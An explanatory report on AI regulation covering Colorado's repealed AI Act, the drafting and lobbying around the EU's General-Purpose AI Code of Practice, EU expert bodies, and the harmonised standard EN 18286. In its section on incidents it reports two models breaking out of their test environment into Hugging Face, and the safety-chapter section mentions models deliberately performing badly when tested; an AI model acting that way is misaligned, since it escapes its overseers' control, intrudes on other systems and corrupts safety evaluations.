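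The complaint about having to explain decisions was weaker. For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, even when a formula made the decision. Complex models make this harder, but perhaps a company shouldn't use a model to reject people if it can't explain why they were rejected.

The act also did not define how much difference between groups was too much. New York City's audits produce a number, though employers can ignore it. In Colorado, each company would have chosen its own measures, and a court would have decided years later whether it had taken reasonable care. The safe harbour for companies that followed NIST's framework reduced the legal risk from this uncertainty but did not provide a number.

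An official task force reported in early 2025 that the two sides agreed on some small changes and firmly disagreed on the main ones. Legislators tried again at a special session in August, but developers, the businesses that buy their systems and consumer groups could not agree on who should be liable, and the legislature only moved the starting date from February to June 2026. On 14 May 2026 it repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). No company ever had to comply with the 2024 act, so the industry's claim that its duties were impossible to meet was never tested.

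The replacement covers "automated decision-making technology". It drops the general duty of care and the yearly assessments, and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. The new duties are easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a rejected tenant received a notice. But one tenant's notice doesn't show whether the software rejects Black applicants twice as often as white ones. Someone has to review all the decisions together to find that out, and the old act's assessments required companies to do so.

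Enforcement is uncertain too. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the old act in April 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended as a result, but that the attorney general was still going ahead with a hearing on 26 October about detailed rules for the new act.

Connecticut has since passed a narrower law, which began to apply on 1 October 2026. According to Mills, it requires employers announcing mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved. Most employers can answer this yes-or-no question more honestly than they could have estimated the percentage in the federal draft, although a company that doesn't want to blame AI can easily say no.

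## Experts appointed by the European Commission

In 2024 the European Commission let thirteen outside experts write the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. This went further than California, where the governor asked three academics for a report and left the drafting to legislators. The Commission has also appointed experts who can only advise, some in 2018, before it had proposed any AI law, and many more in June 2026, two months before it gained the power to fine model developers.

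| Body | Who chose the members | What it could write | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group, 2018 to 2020 (52 members) | The Commission, after an open call | Ethics guidelines and policy recommendations | The Commission, by ignoring them, then Parliament and the Council |
| Authors of the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025 (13) | The AI Office, a unit of the Commission | The text of the Code | The Commission and national governments, by rejecting it. Companies could also refuse to sign |
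| Scientific Panel, since June 2026 (60) | The Commission, after an open call | Opinions, and formal alerts about risky models | The AI Office, which decides how to respond |
| Advisory Forum, since June 2026 (174) | The Commission, from more than 700 applicants | Opinions, usually on request | The Commission |

### The High-Level Expert Group

The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018, with Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, as chair. The members included academics, consumer advocates and digital rights campaigners, along with employees of Google, IBM, SAP, Bosch and Zalando. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments and finished the text in April 2019. It then turned the guidelines into a checklist, which more than 350 organisations tried in an early version before the group completed it in 2020.

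The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, written by the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The guidelines were not legally binding, but the Commission was unusually explicit about drawing on them, writing in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act that it had derived the duties for high-risk systems from them.

| Requirement of 2019 | Closest match in the AI Act |
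|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, on human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on data quality. Privacy stays with data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13, on instructions for users, and Article 50, on chatbots and generated content |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Part of Article 10, which requires checks for bias in data |
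| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes, under Article 95 |
| Accountability | Articles 9 and 17, on managing risk and quality |

The requirements that carried over best into law were the ones engineers could turn into tasks. For human oversight, the guidelines suggested that a person might approve each decision, watch the system as it runs, or keep the power to decide when to use it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people supervising them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. "Societal well-being" suggests no such task, and legislators left most of it to voluntary codes.

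Some members complained about industry's influence. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, wrote in Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019 that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. He and Urs Bergmann of Zalando had the job of listing "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Metzinger, industry members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines listed a shorter set of "critical concerns" instead. He called this "ethics washing", though he also thought nobody had produced better guidelines.

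This is one member's account, but if he is right, the industry's success was short-lived. The critical concerns included AI systems that do not disclose that they are AI and the mass scoring of citizens. Legislators were not bound by the 52 appointees' compromise, and the Act now requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines and bans social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

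The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but legislators left the details to a code of practice, due by 2 May 2025. In September 2024 the AI Office appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs to write it. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, and Markus Anderljung, who had sent NIST comments on its framework two years earlier. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), the office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. Companies, which had held seats in the 2018 expert group, could only comment on the drafts.

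The experts split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, which concern nearly all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with systemic risk: how to assess it, how to reduce it by technical means, and how a company should organise itself to manage it. About 1,000 people from nearly 400 organisations took part. The experts received 427 submissions before they started, 354 on the first draft of November 2024 and 336 on the second draft of December 2024. The third draft followed in March 2025 and the final text on 10 July, ten weeks late.

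Model providers had more access to the drafters than other participants did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with LobbyControl that draws on interviews and leaked papers, reports that the drafters held special workshops with model providers. Fifteen US companies were on the list of providers, nearly half of the total. Other participants joined large online meetings where they could speak only if they had secured a slot. They submitted questions in advance and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office usually took the top ten. They could respond to other speakers only with emojis. According to the two groups' sources, the AI Office promised to circulate the minutes of the provider workshops but never did. Campaigners got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the drafters told them that only minor changes were still possible.

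Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. His claim about equal opportunity is hard to accept because, when the Commission published the third draft, it announced dedicated workshops for model providers and national governments but mentioned only a plan to hold them for campaigners.

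Separate workshops were still a reasonable idea, because the Act invites providers to help draw up the Code and gives everyone else a supporting role, and engineers who test models can tell the drafters whether a measure would work. The problem was secrecy. If a company said in a workshop that some test was impossible, nobody outside could point to a competitor that was already running it.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the AI Office hiring the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the research institute CEPS as consultants to support the drafting. Wavestone had won a "partner of the year" award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, and CEPS's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consultants' work reportedly included summarising written comments for the authors, which is sensitive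 because an author with 354 submissions to read will sometimes read only the summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor who has studied EU ethics rules, told the groups that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

The two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in May 2025, as Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. No ruling seems to have followed. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries about AI in the spring of 2026, none of which concerns the consultancies.

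### How discrimination became optional

One of the experts' main decisions was which risks every signatory would have to assess. The first draft listed six, including large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated mandatory "systemic risks" from "additional risks" that companies only had to consider, and kept discrimination in the mandatory group. The third draft made assessing discrimination optional.

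Before that change, Google and Microsoft had each sent national governments a confidential paper asking for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the two companies used identical wording. This is strong evidence that they shared a text, whether directly or through a trade association, but weaker evidence that the papers caused the change. National governments met the experts who made the change, so the request could have reached them, but the experts could also have come to the same view by reading the Act.

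The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination doesn't belong on the list, because a small model can also reject job applicants for their names, and a better model may do it less. But the definition also mentions harm to fundamental rights and effects that spread at scale. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) relies on this part, arguing that many applications will run on these few models, so a bias in one reaches thousands of employers at once. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission in protest. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint that these duties were "suddenly entirely voluntary".

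Discrimination is also one of the easier risks to test for. A company can send its model 10,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the model ranks one name above the other. The mandatory list includes the risk that people could lose control of a model, and nobody has a comparably simple test for that.

The final text partly reversed this change. Every signatory must assess four risks: loss of control, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a company looks for further systemic risks, it must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, but it decides whether any risk it finds this way meets the definition of systemic risk.

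### Outside evaluators, from draft to draft

Microsoft persuaded legislators in 2023 to leave independent experts out of the AI Act's rules on testing. The Code's drafters put them back, asking in their first draft for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, praised the third draft for making it harder for companies to exclude themselves, which suggests that the second had given them more ways to do so.

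*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobby register, then argued that outside testing should be optional. It is probably Microsoft's, because the register's record of the project that lists the paper has the same timestamp, to the second, as a change to the company's entry in Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). The paper makes two good points, that the Act allows either internal or external testing and that few outsiders are qualified to test for these risks. Comparing its requests with the final text shows what the industry got in the last round.

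| Request on the third draft | Final text |
|---|---|
| Make outside evaluation optional | Refused. It is required, with two exceptions |
| Take harmful manipulation off the mandatory list | Refused |
| Drop the reporting of near misses | Partly granted. Companies need not report each one, but a near miss can oblige them to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model |
| Drop set qualifications for test teams, such as a PhD | Partly granted. A PhD is one of several examples, which include three years of relevant work |
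| Drop the assessment of each new model four weeks after notifying the Commission | Granted. Only the company's general safety framework is due then |
| Test only in languages the provider claims to support | The final text has no rule on languages |

The experts refused the two most important requests. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Code kept outside evaluation despite earlier talk of removing it. Most of the experts' concessions are also sensible, since a company can say little about a model's risks before it finishes training the model.

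Under the final text, a developer releasing a new flagship model must find evaluators who don't depend on the developer financially or operationally. It must give them enough time, usually at least 20 working days, and suitable access, which can include a version of the model without its safeguards. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no more capable or risky than one it has already assessed. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception deserves watching because the developer judges who is qualified and loses time if it finds someone.

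### Copyright, from draft to draft

EU copyright law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages automated crawlers should not visit. This protection is limited because the file applies only to its own site. A novelist can block crawlers from her site, but the file does not protect a copy of her book in a data set that somebody else collected.

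The first two drafts dealt with this by requiring "copyright due diligence" on data sets from third parties. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft reduced the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), has no such duty and only states that copyright law still applies to this material.

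No developer can check every title in a collection of millions of books, so the companies had a reasonable argument against a strict version of the rule. But a modest version would have been easy to follow. A developer could ask its supplier where the data came from and refuse any set that includes LibGen, a well-known library of pirated books that Meta used to train Llama 3. The final text does tell signatories to keep their crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent infringers. This measure would probably not apply to a developer that buys such a library or downloads it in bulk, though, because neither is crawling.

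Another copyright measure became stricter in the final text. The second draft prohibited infringing uses of a model, but the third required only "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works. The final text requires technical safeguards against such outputs and, for most models, terms of service that ban infringing uses. Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation in April 2025, before this change, so its account of steady dilution is accurate only up to the third draft.

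### The last weeks and the signatures

Successive drafts of the Code are public up to March 2025, after which the drafters worked in private. In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz, a director at the Commission until that year, was well placed to hear of this, but the article names no companies or dates. The US government had also written to the Commission to object to the Code.

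The companies' strongest means of pressure was the threat not to sign, because a voluntary code that nobody signs is useless. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the text was final, that it would not sign. The Commission cared a great deal about whether the other companies signed, and the experts drafting the Code must have known it. Google signed at the end of July while criticising the Code's effect on European competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

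*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the large Chinese developers are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but have to find their own way of proving that they do.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, approved the Code as adequate. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information about energy use, while the Code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. The Commission replied that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole, not edit it. In February 2026 the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain this position, according to the European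 Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the Commission is right, thirteen appointed experts can in practice loosen a duty that Parliament and the Council wrote, and the Commission can stop them only by rejecting the Code's 39 other measures too.

### Since enforcement began

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents from model providers, test their models, restrict access to the market and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office expects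 providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Regulators may therefore judge Meta's alternative measures against the Code, which Meta refused to sign.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The experts who wrote the safety chapter had called for a whistleblower channel when they published it. The Code's signatories meet in a task force that the office chairs. At the fourth meeting, in July, they discussed how to monitor models after release and what to publish about their web crawlers, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Campaigners don't sit on the task force, whose meetings may influence how companies read the Code as much as its wording does.

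A serious incident has already raised doubts about the reporting rules. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from outside their test environment. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The Code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. OpenAI may have missed the deadline, published before it expired, or decided that the break-in was not serious enough to report. It may also have told the AI Office in confidence without Benifei knowing. The incident happened before the office could punish late reports, so it is a limited test of the rules.

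### Is the safety chapter sound?

Compliance with parts of the safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, is unusually easy to measure. Companies must protect their models from theft by, at a minimum, an outside group comparable to ten professional hackers with several months and €1 million to spend. A company can test its security by hiring such a team and giving it that budget. Lawyers working without technical experts would probably have written a vaguer requirement, such as "adequate security". The minimum doesn't include foreign intelligence services, which have far more money, unless the company expects them to attack.

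The rules on dangerous capabilities are looser. For each of the four mandatory risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. But the company chooses the levels. One company might set its limit where a model doubles the number of steps that biology students complete in making a virus, and another where a model increases it fivefold. Both limits are measurable, but a model that triples the number would exceed only the first. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the final text gives less detail than earlier drafts on what a company's risk framework should contain.

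The Code shares this weakness with California's SB 53 and the state laws that rely on NIST's framework, but does more to contain it. A company must add a safety margin, justify its limits to the AI Office, and hold back any model whose risks the company finds unacceptable. The office can now test the model itself, so it can check a company's justification for a very loose limit. Companies must also guard against models that deliberately perform badly when they detect a test, a problem that NIST's profile on generative AI leaves out.

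The chapter fits three of its four mandatory risks well, since weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control plausibly become more dangerous as models improve. Manipulation fits less clearly because, as the lobby paper argued, much depends on the product built around the model. The largest omission is discrimination. The companies answer that the Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover a firm that builds hiring software on top of a model. That was a fair answer in 2025, but the 2026 amendments postponed those rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now the AI Act does little about a biased model that thousands of employers use.

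*Compliance* depends partly on how many companies the rules cover. The authors assumed 5 to 15 and warned the Commission that the Act's compute threshold would soon cover many more. The chapter is demanding but realistic for 5 to 15 companies, because much of it resembles what the leading laboratories already do and it lets small companies write shorter reports. The shortage of qualified evaluators is an obstacle, and the AI Office's own lack of staff may be a bigger one. In July 2025 the authors said that its AI safety unit should grow to 100 people and that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier AI development.

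The chapter is partly self-updating, because it often requires "state of the art" methods instead of naming them. It defines the state of the art as going beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves, so a company can't defend an outdated test by showing that its competitors use it too. Changing the Code itself is harder, because signatories would have to sign any new version, as the experts acknowledged in the third draft. They recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, and left the mechanism to the Commission. Companies can refuse to sign a revision they dislike, which gives them the same leverage over each update that they had over the original.

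### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced both bodies on 1 June 2026. The Scientific Panel has 60 members and advises mainly on general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority can issue a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category but has not been placed there. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or place it in the category. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse. The office can use panel members to carry out its own tests.

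The alert could fix a weakness in the Act. Suppose a developer trains a model with slightly less computing power than the threshold, and a member of the panel finds that it is as good at planning cyberattacks as models above the threshold. The company has no reason to disclose this. If 31 of the 60 members agree, they can formally submit their reasons to the Commission, and officials would find it awkward to do nothing.

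Panel members may not have conflicting interests in AI providers or take instructions from anyone, and they must publish a declaration of their interests. The AI Office has to manage any conflicts that arise. These rules exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models, because they work for the companies that build them. Each country in the European Economic Area, which includes the EU, has at least one seat, no country has more than three, and at least 80 percent of members must come from the area. That leaves at most 12 seats for the rest of the world, including the United States and Britain, where most of the experience of testing these models is. Academics can still do the panel's work if they get enough access, because it requires recognising a dangerous model, not training one.

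Unlike the panel, the Advisory Forum gives seats to interested parties. Its 174 members come from companies, campaign groups and universities. They elect their own co-chairs and advise on the whole Act when the Commission or the AI Board asks. Members don't need the independence that the panel requires, because the interests they represent are known. The forum is too large to settle technical arguments well, but members can meet in smaller groups.

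Neither the panel nor the forum has much of a public record yet. The Future of Life Institute's overview from early July describes the panel's powers but doesn't mention any use of them. The forum's members had not yet voted on its rules of procedure when the European Commission described its work. The European standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI each have a permanent seat on the forum. The third draft of the Code describes the Code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

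## European standards committees

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a medical device. The Act sets short, general duties for the companies that make these systems. Article 15, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no figure. Legislators left the detail to harmonised standards, which private committees write at the Commission's request.

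Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that set "essential requirements" and leave engineers to work out how to meet them. This approach suits AI fairly well, because the tolerable error rate depends on the use, and Parliament could hardly agree on a figure for each use. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do are presumed to comply with the law.

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

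CEN and CENELEC, its counterpart for electrical engineering, write the AI standards. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, the two organisations set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to work on AI. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 and revised its request in 2025, after the Act's text was final. The request covers ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and cybersecurity.

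Most experts join JTC 21 through a national body, which appoints them and sends a delegation to the main meetings. They draft in working groups and try to reach consensus. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as observers. These officials explain what the Act requires and warn the experts about text that the Commission would reject, but they don't vote or draft. Adam Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that another 17 organisations have partner or liaison status, which lets them comment.

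A finished draft goes to public enquiry. For 12 weeks, national bodies accept comments from anyone in their country, and then they vote. After the experts revise the text, the national bodies normally vote again, and the larger countries' votes count for more. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard if it passes.

A new standard has no special legal status at first. The Commission checks it against a list of criteria. For example, the text must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and anyone who repeats a test in the standard should get the same result. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of compliance begins. A national government or the European Parliament can object later, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

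EN 18286 was the first AI standard to complete all these steps. It describes a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the law.

| Step | Who acts | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | May 2023, revised in 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in a JTC 21 working group | Until October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National bodies, and the public through them | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
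| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed on 11 June 2026 |
| Publication | CEN and CENELEC | July 2026 |
| Citation | Commission | In force on 14 October 2026 |

CEN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the date of the vote, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the date of the citation.

Countries don't always keep to the European timetable. Germany's standards body, DIN, published its bilingual edition of the draft on 20 February 2026, four weeks after the European enquiry closed, and took comments until 20 April (DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). Germans who read the draft then could still influence their country's vote in June, but had probably missed the main chance to change the text.

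### Who takes part

It is hard to find out who writes these standards. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 percent of 143 JTC 21 members worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched two months later. In the questionnaire's results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

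Both figures could have been reported honestly. A self-employed consultant might count as an independent in the questionnaire and as a consultant in the campaigners' list. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer the questionnaire. Neither figure shows who wrote what, and a company engineer who works on standards full time will usually write more than an academic who joins in the evenings.

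Outsiders can't easily find out who employs the experts on the committee. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants should not reveal other participants' identities or employers without consent. An expert appointed by France could work for a university, a French start-up or a consultancy whose client is an American cloud company.

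Campaign groups and unions have a real presence. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that a four-day plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 drew about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries. They included the consumer association ANEC, the children's rights group 5Rights, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, runs the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group.

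The main burden of taking part is time. An expert who attended two four-day plenaries a year and spent two hours a week on calls would give up about 20 working days a year, not counting time reading drafts. EN 18286 took more than three years from request to citation. A large company can treat those 20 days as a small part of an engineer's job, while a campaign group might lose a tenth of its only technical employee's working time.

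The EU pays some groups to take part. On average, SBS receives €1.65 million a year, ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. This money covers their work on standards for every kind of product. The total, about €4.2 million, is less than half of what Meta declares for lobbying in Brussels. The Commission acknowledges that long processes and high costs still make it hard for these groups to contribute. The EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, calls for more funding and simpler access in its opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*.

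### Why the international standards were not enough

ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, had already published AI standards, and JTC 21 could have saved years by relying on them. Europe adopted several, including ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. But a European standard is harmonised only if the Commission has requested and cited it, and the Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not be used to meet the quality management duty in Article 17 of the Act. It found that the two differ fundamentally in their aims and in how they define risk.

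In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 2,000 reliable borrowers a year, mostly people with foreign names, and the lender loses €100 of profit on each. Measured against the lender's objectives, this is a €200,000 loss, which the lender might accept if a better model cost more. Under the AI Act, the problem is that 2,000 people were refused loans, possibly illegally. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask organisations to assess how their systems affect people, but it lets them weigh those effects against their other aims.

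The Commission was right to refuse, because regulators would otherwise have had to presume that this lender's management system met the law. The work companies have already done to follow ISO/IEC 42001 is still useful, though. BSI, the British standards body, tells them on its page for EN 18286, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), to use a mapping between their existing system and the Act's duties.

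The refusal also affected who controls the text. American and Chinese delegations vote in ISO, but only European national bodies vote in CEN and CENELEC. US companies still take part through their European offices.

### What EN 18286 adds to Article 17

Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a documented quality management system and lists 13 things it must include. They include a strategy for complying with the Act, tests before, during and after development, and a statement of who is responsible for what. Most items are only a line or two long. A company could write one page on each and claim to comply, and an inspector would struggle to explain what was missing.

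CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a set of requirements and guidance on how to define a quality management system, put it into practice and maintain it. Putting the system into practice and maintaining it matter most, because procedures often exist only on paper. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a company that sells hiring software, for example, to have test procedures and to specify how often it runs them. An auditor working from the standard can also ask who ran the most recent test, what it found and what the company changed afterwards.

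EN 18286 also uses "quality" differently from ISO 9001, the quality management standard most companies know. ISO 9001 is largely about satisfying customers. The customer for hiring software is the employer, who may be satisfied with a tool that rejects every applicant over 50. Smith explains that quality in EN 18286 means compliance with the whole AI Act, which includes the tool's effects on rejected applicants.

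But following EN 18286 creates a presumption of compliance only with Article 17, which the standard was written to support, and does not show whether the software is any good. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* mentions that EN 18286 also deals with risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. The detailed requirements on those subjects belong in separate standards, which the committee has not finished.

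### Late standards and the postponed law

The Commission first asked for all the standards by 30 April 2025 and later extended the deadline to the end of August. That April, ETUC was already telling its newsletter readers to expect delays. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at a meeting late in the year, when only EN 18286 had reached public enquiry.

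The other main standards are still in development. They include prEN 18228 on risk management ("pr" marks a draft) and prEN 18229, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight in its first part and accuracy and robustness in its second. Separate drafts cover cybersecurity, data sets, bias and conformity assessment. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. The published ones include technical reports, which set no requirements, and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists.

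To speed up standards development, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version of the standard. They called this measure exceptional and temporary. A standard might therefore be published, and perhaps cited, with a mistake that a critic had already found. The catalogue records a formal vote on EN 18286, so the committee apparently did not use the shortcut for its first standard.

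The EU then postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. Those for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have linked the starting dates to the availability of standards or other support. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun.

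The opening paragraphs of the regulation attribute the heavier-than-expected burden on companies to late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also failed to publish its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk by 2 February 2026, the second deadline it had missed.

Fixed dates are the better choice. If the duties had started only when the standards were ready, any company on the committee could have gained time by arguing over a draft. The Commission's proposal limited this problem by setting final dates, but a company could still have gained months. With fixed dates, however, the duties may begin before the standards are finished. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU has only gained time, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems,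 and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. The postponement leaves the main duties in place, so the same dispute could return in 2027.

### Is the delay worth it, and should these committees decide?

Careful review caused some of the delay. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft and found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A bad harmonised standard can do more damage than a late one, because companies can rely on it until the Commission withdraws the citation.

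Careful drafting explains only part of the delay. The Commission allowed 23 months for standards on ten subjects, though a single European standard often takes about three years. It also sent its first request a year before the AI Act was adopted, so the experts started work from a text that legislators were still rewriting. The experts also have other jobs and must reach consensus, which is slow even when the text is settled.

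The more serious objection is that some of the committee's choices are not technical. Suppose the standard on bias has to say when hiring software treats two groups too differently. If it sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8, private experts will have decided how much inequality a regulator should normally accept. If it sets no figure, each company will choose its own, which is the weakness of the state laws that protect companies for following NIST's framework. Either way, rejected applicants could still sue under discrimination law, but few would know they had a claim.

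The Ombudsman took up this issue in September 2025 after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* noted that the standards bodies would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how to protect fundamental rights. The Commission replied that it monitors the drafting, assesses the result and decides whether to cite it, but has no power to interfere with technical content as long as a standard complies with the law. A minimum ratio for hiring software is technical content and also a judgment about rights, so the Commission could approve it on technical grounds without anyone accountable to voters having considered the judgment about rights.

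The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

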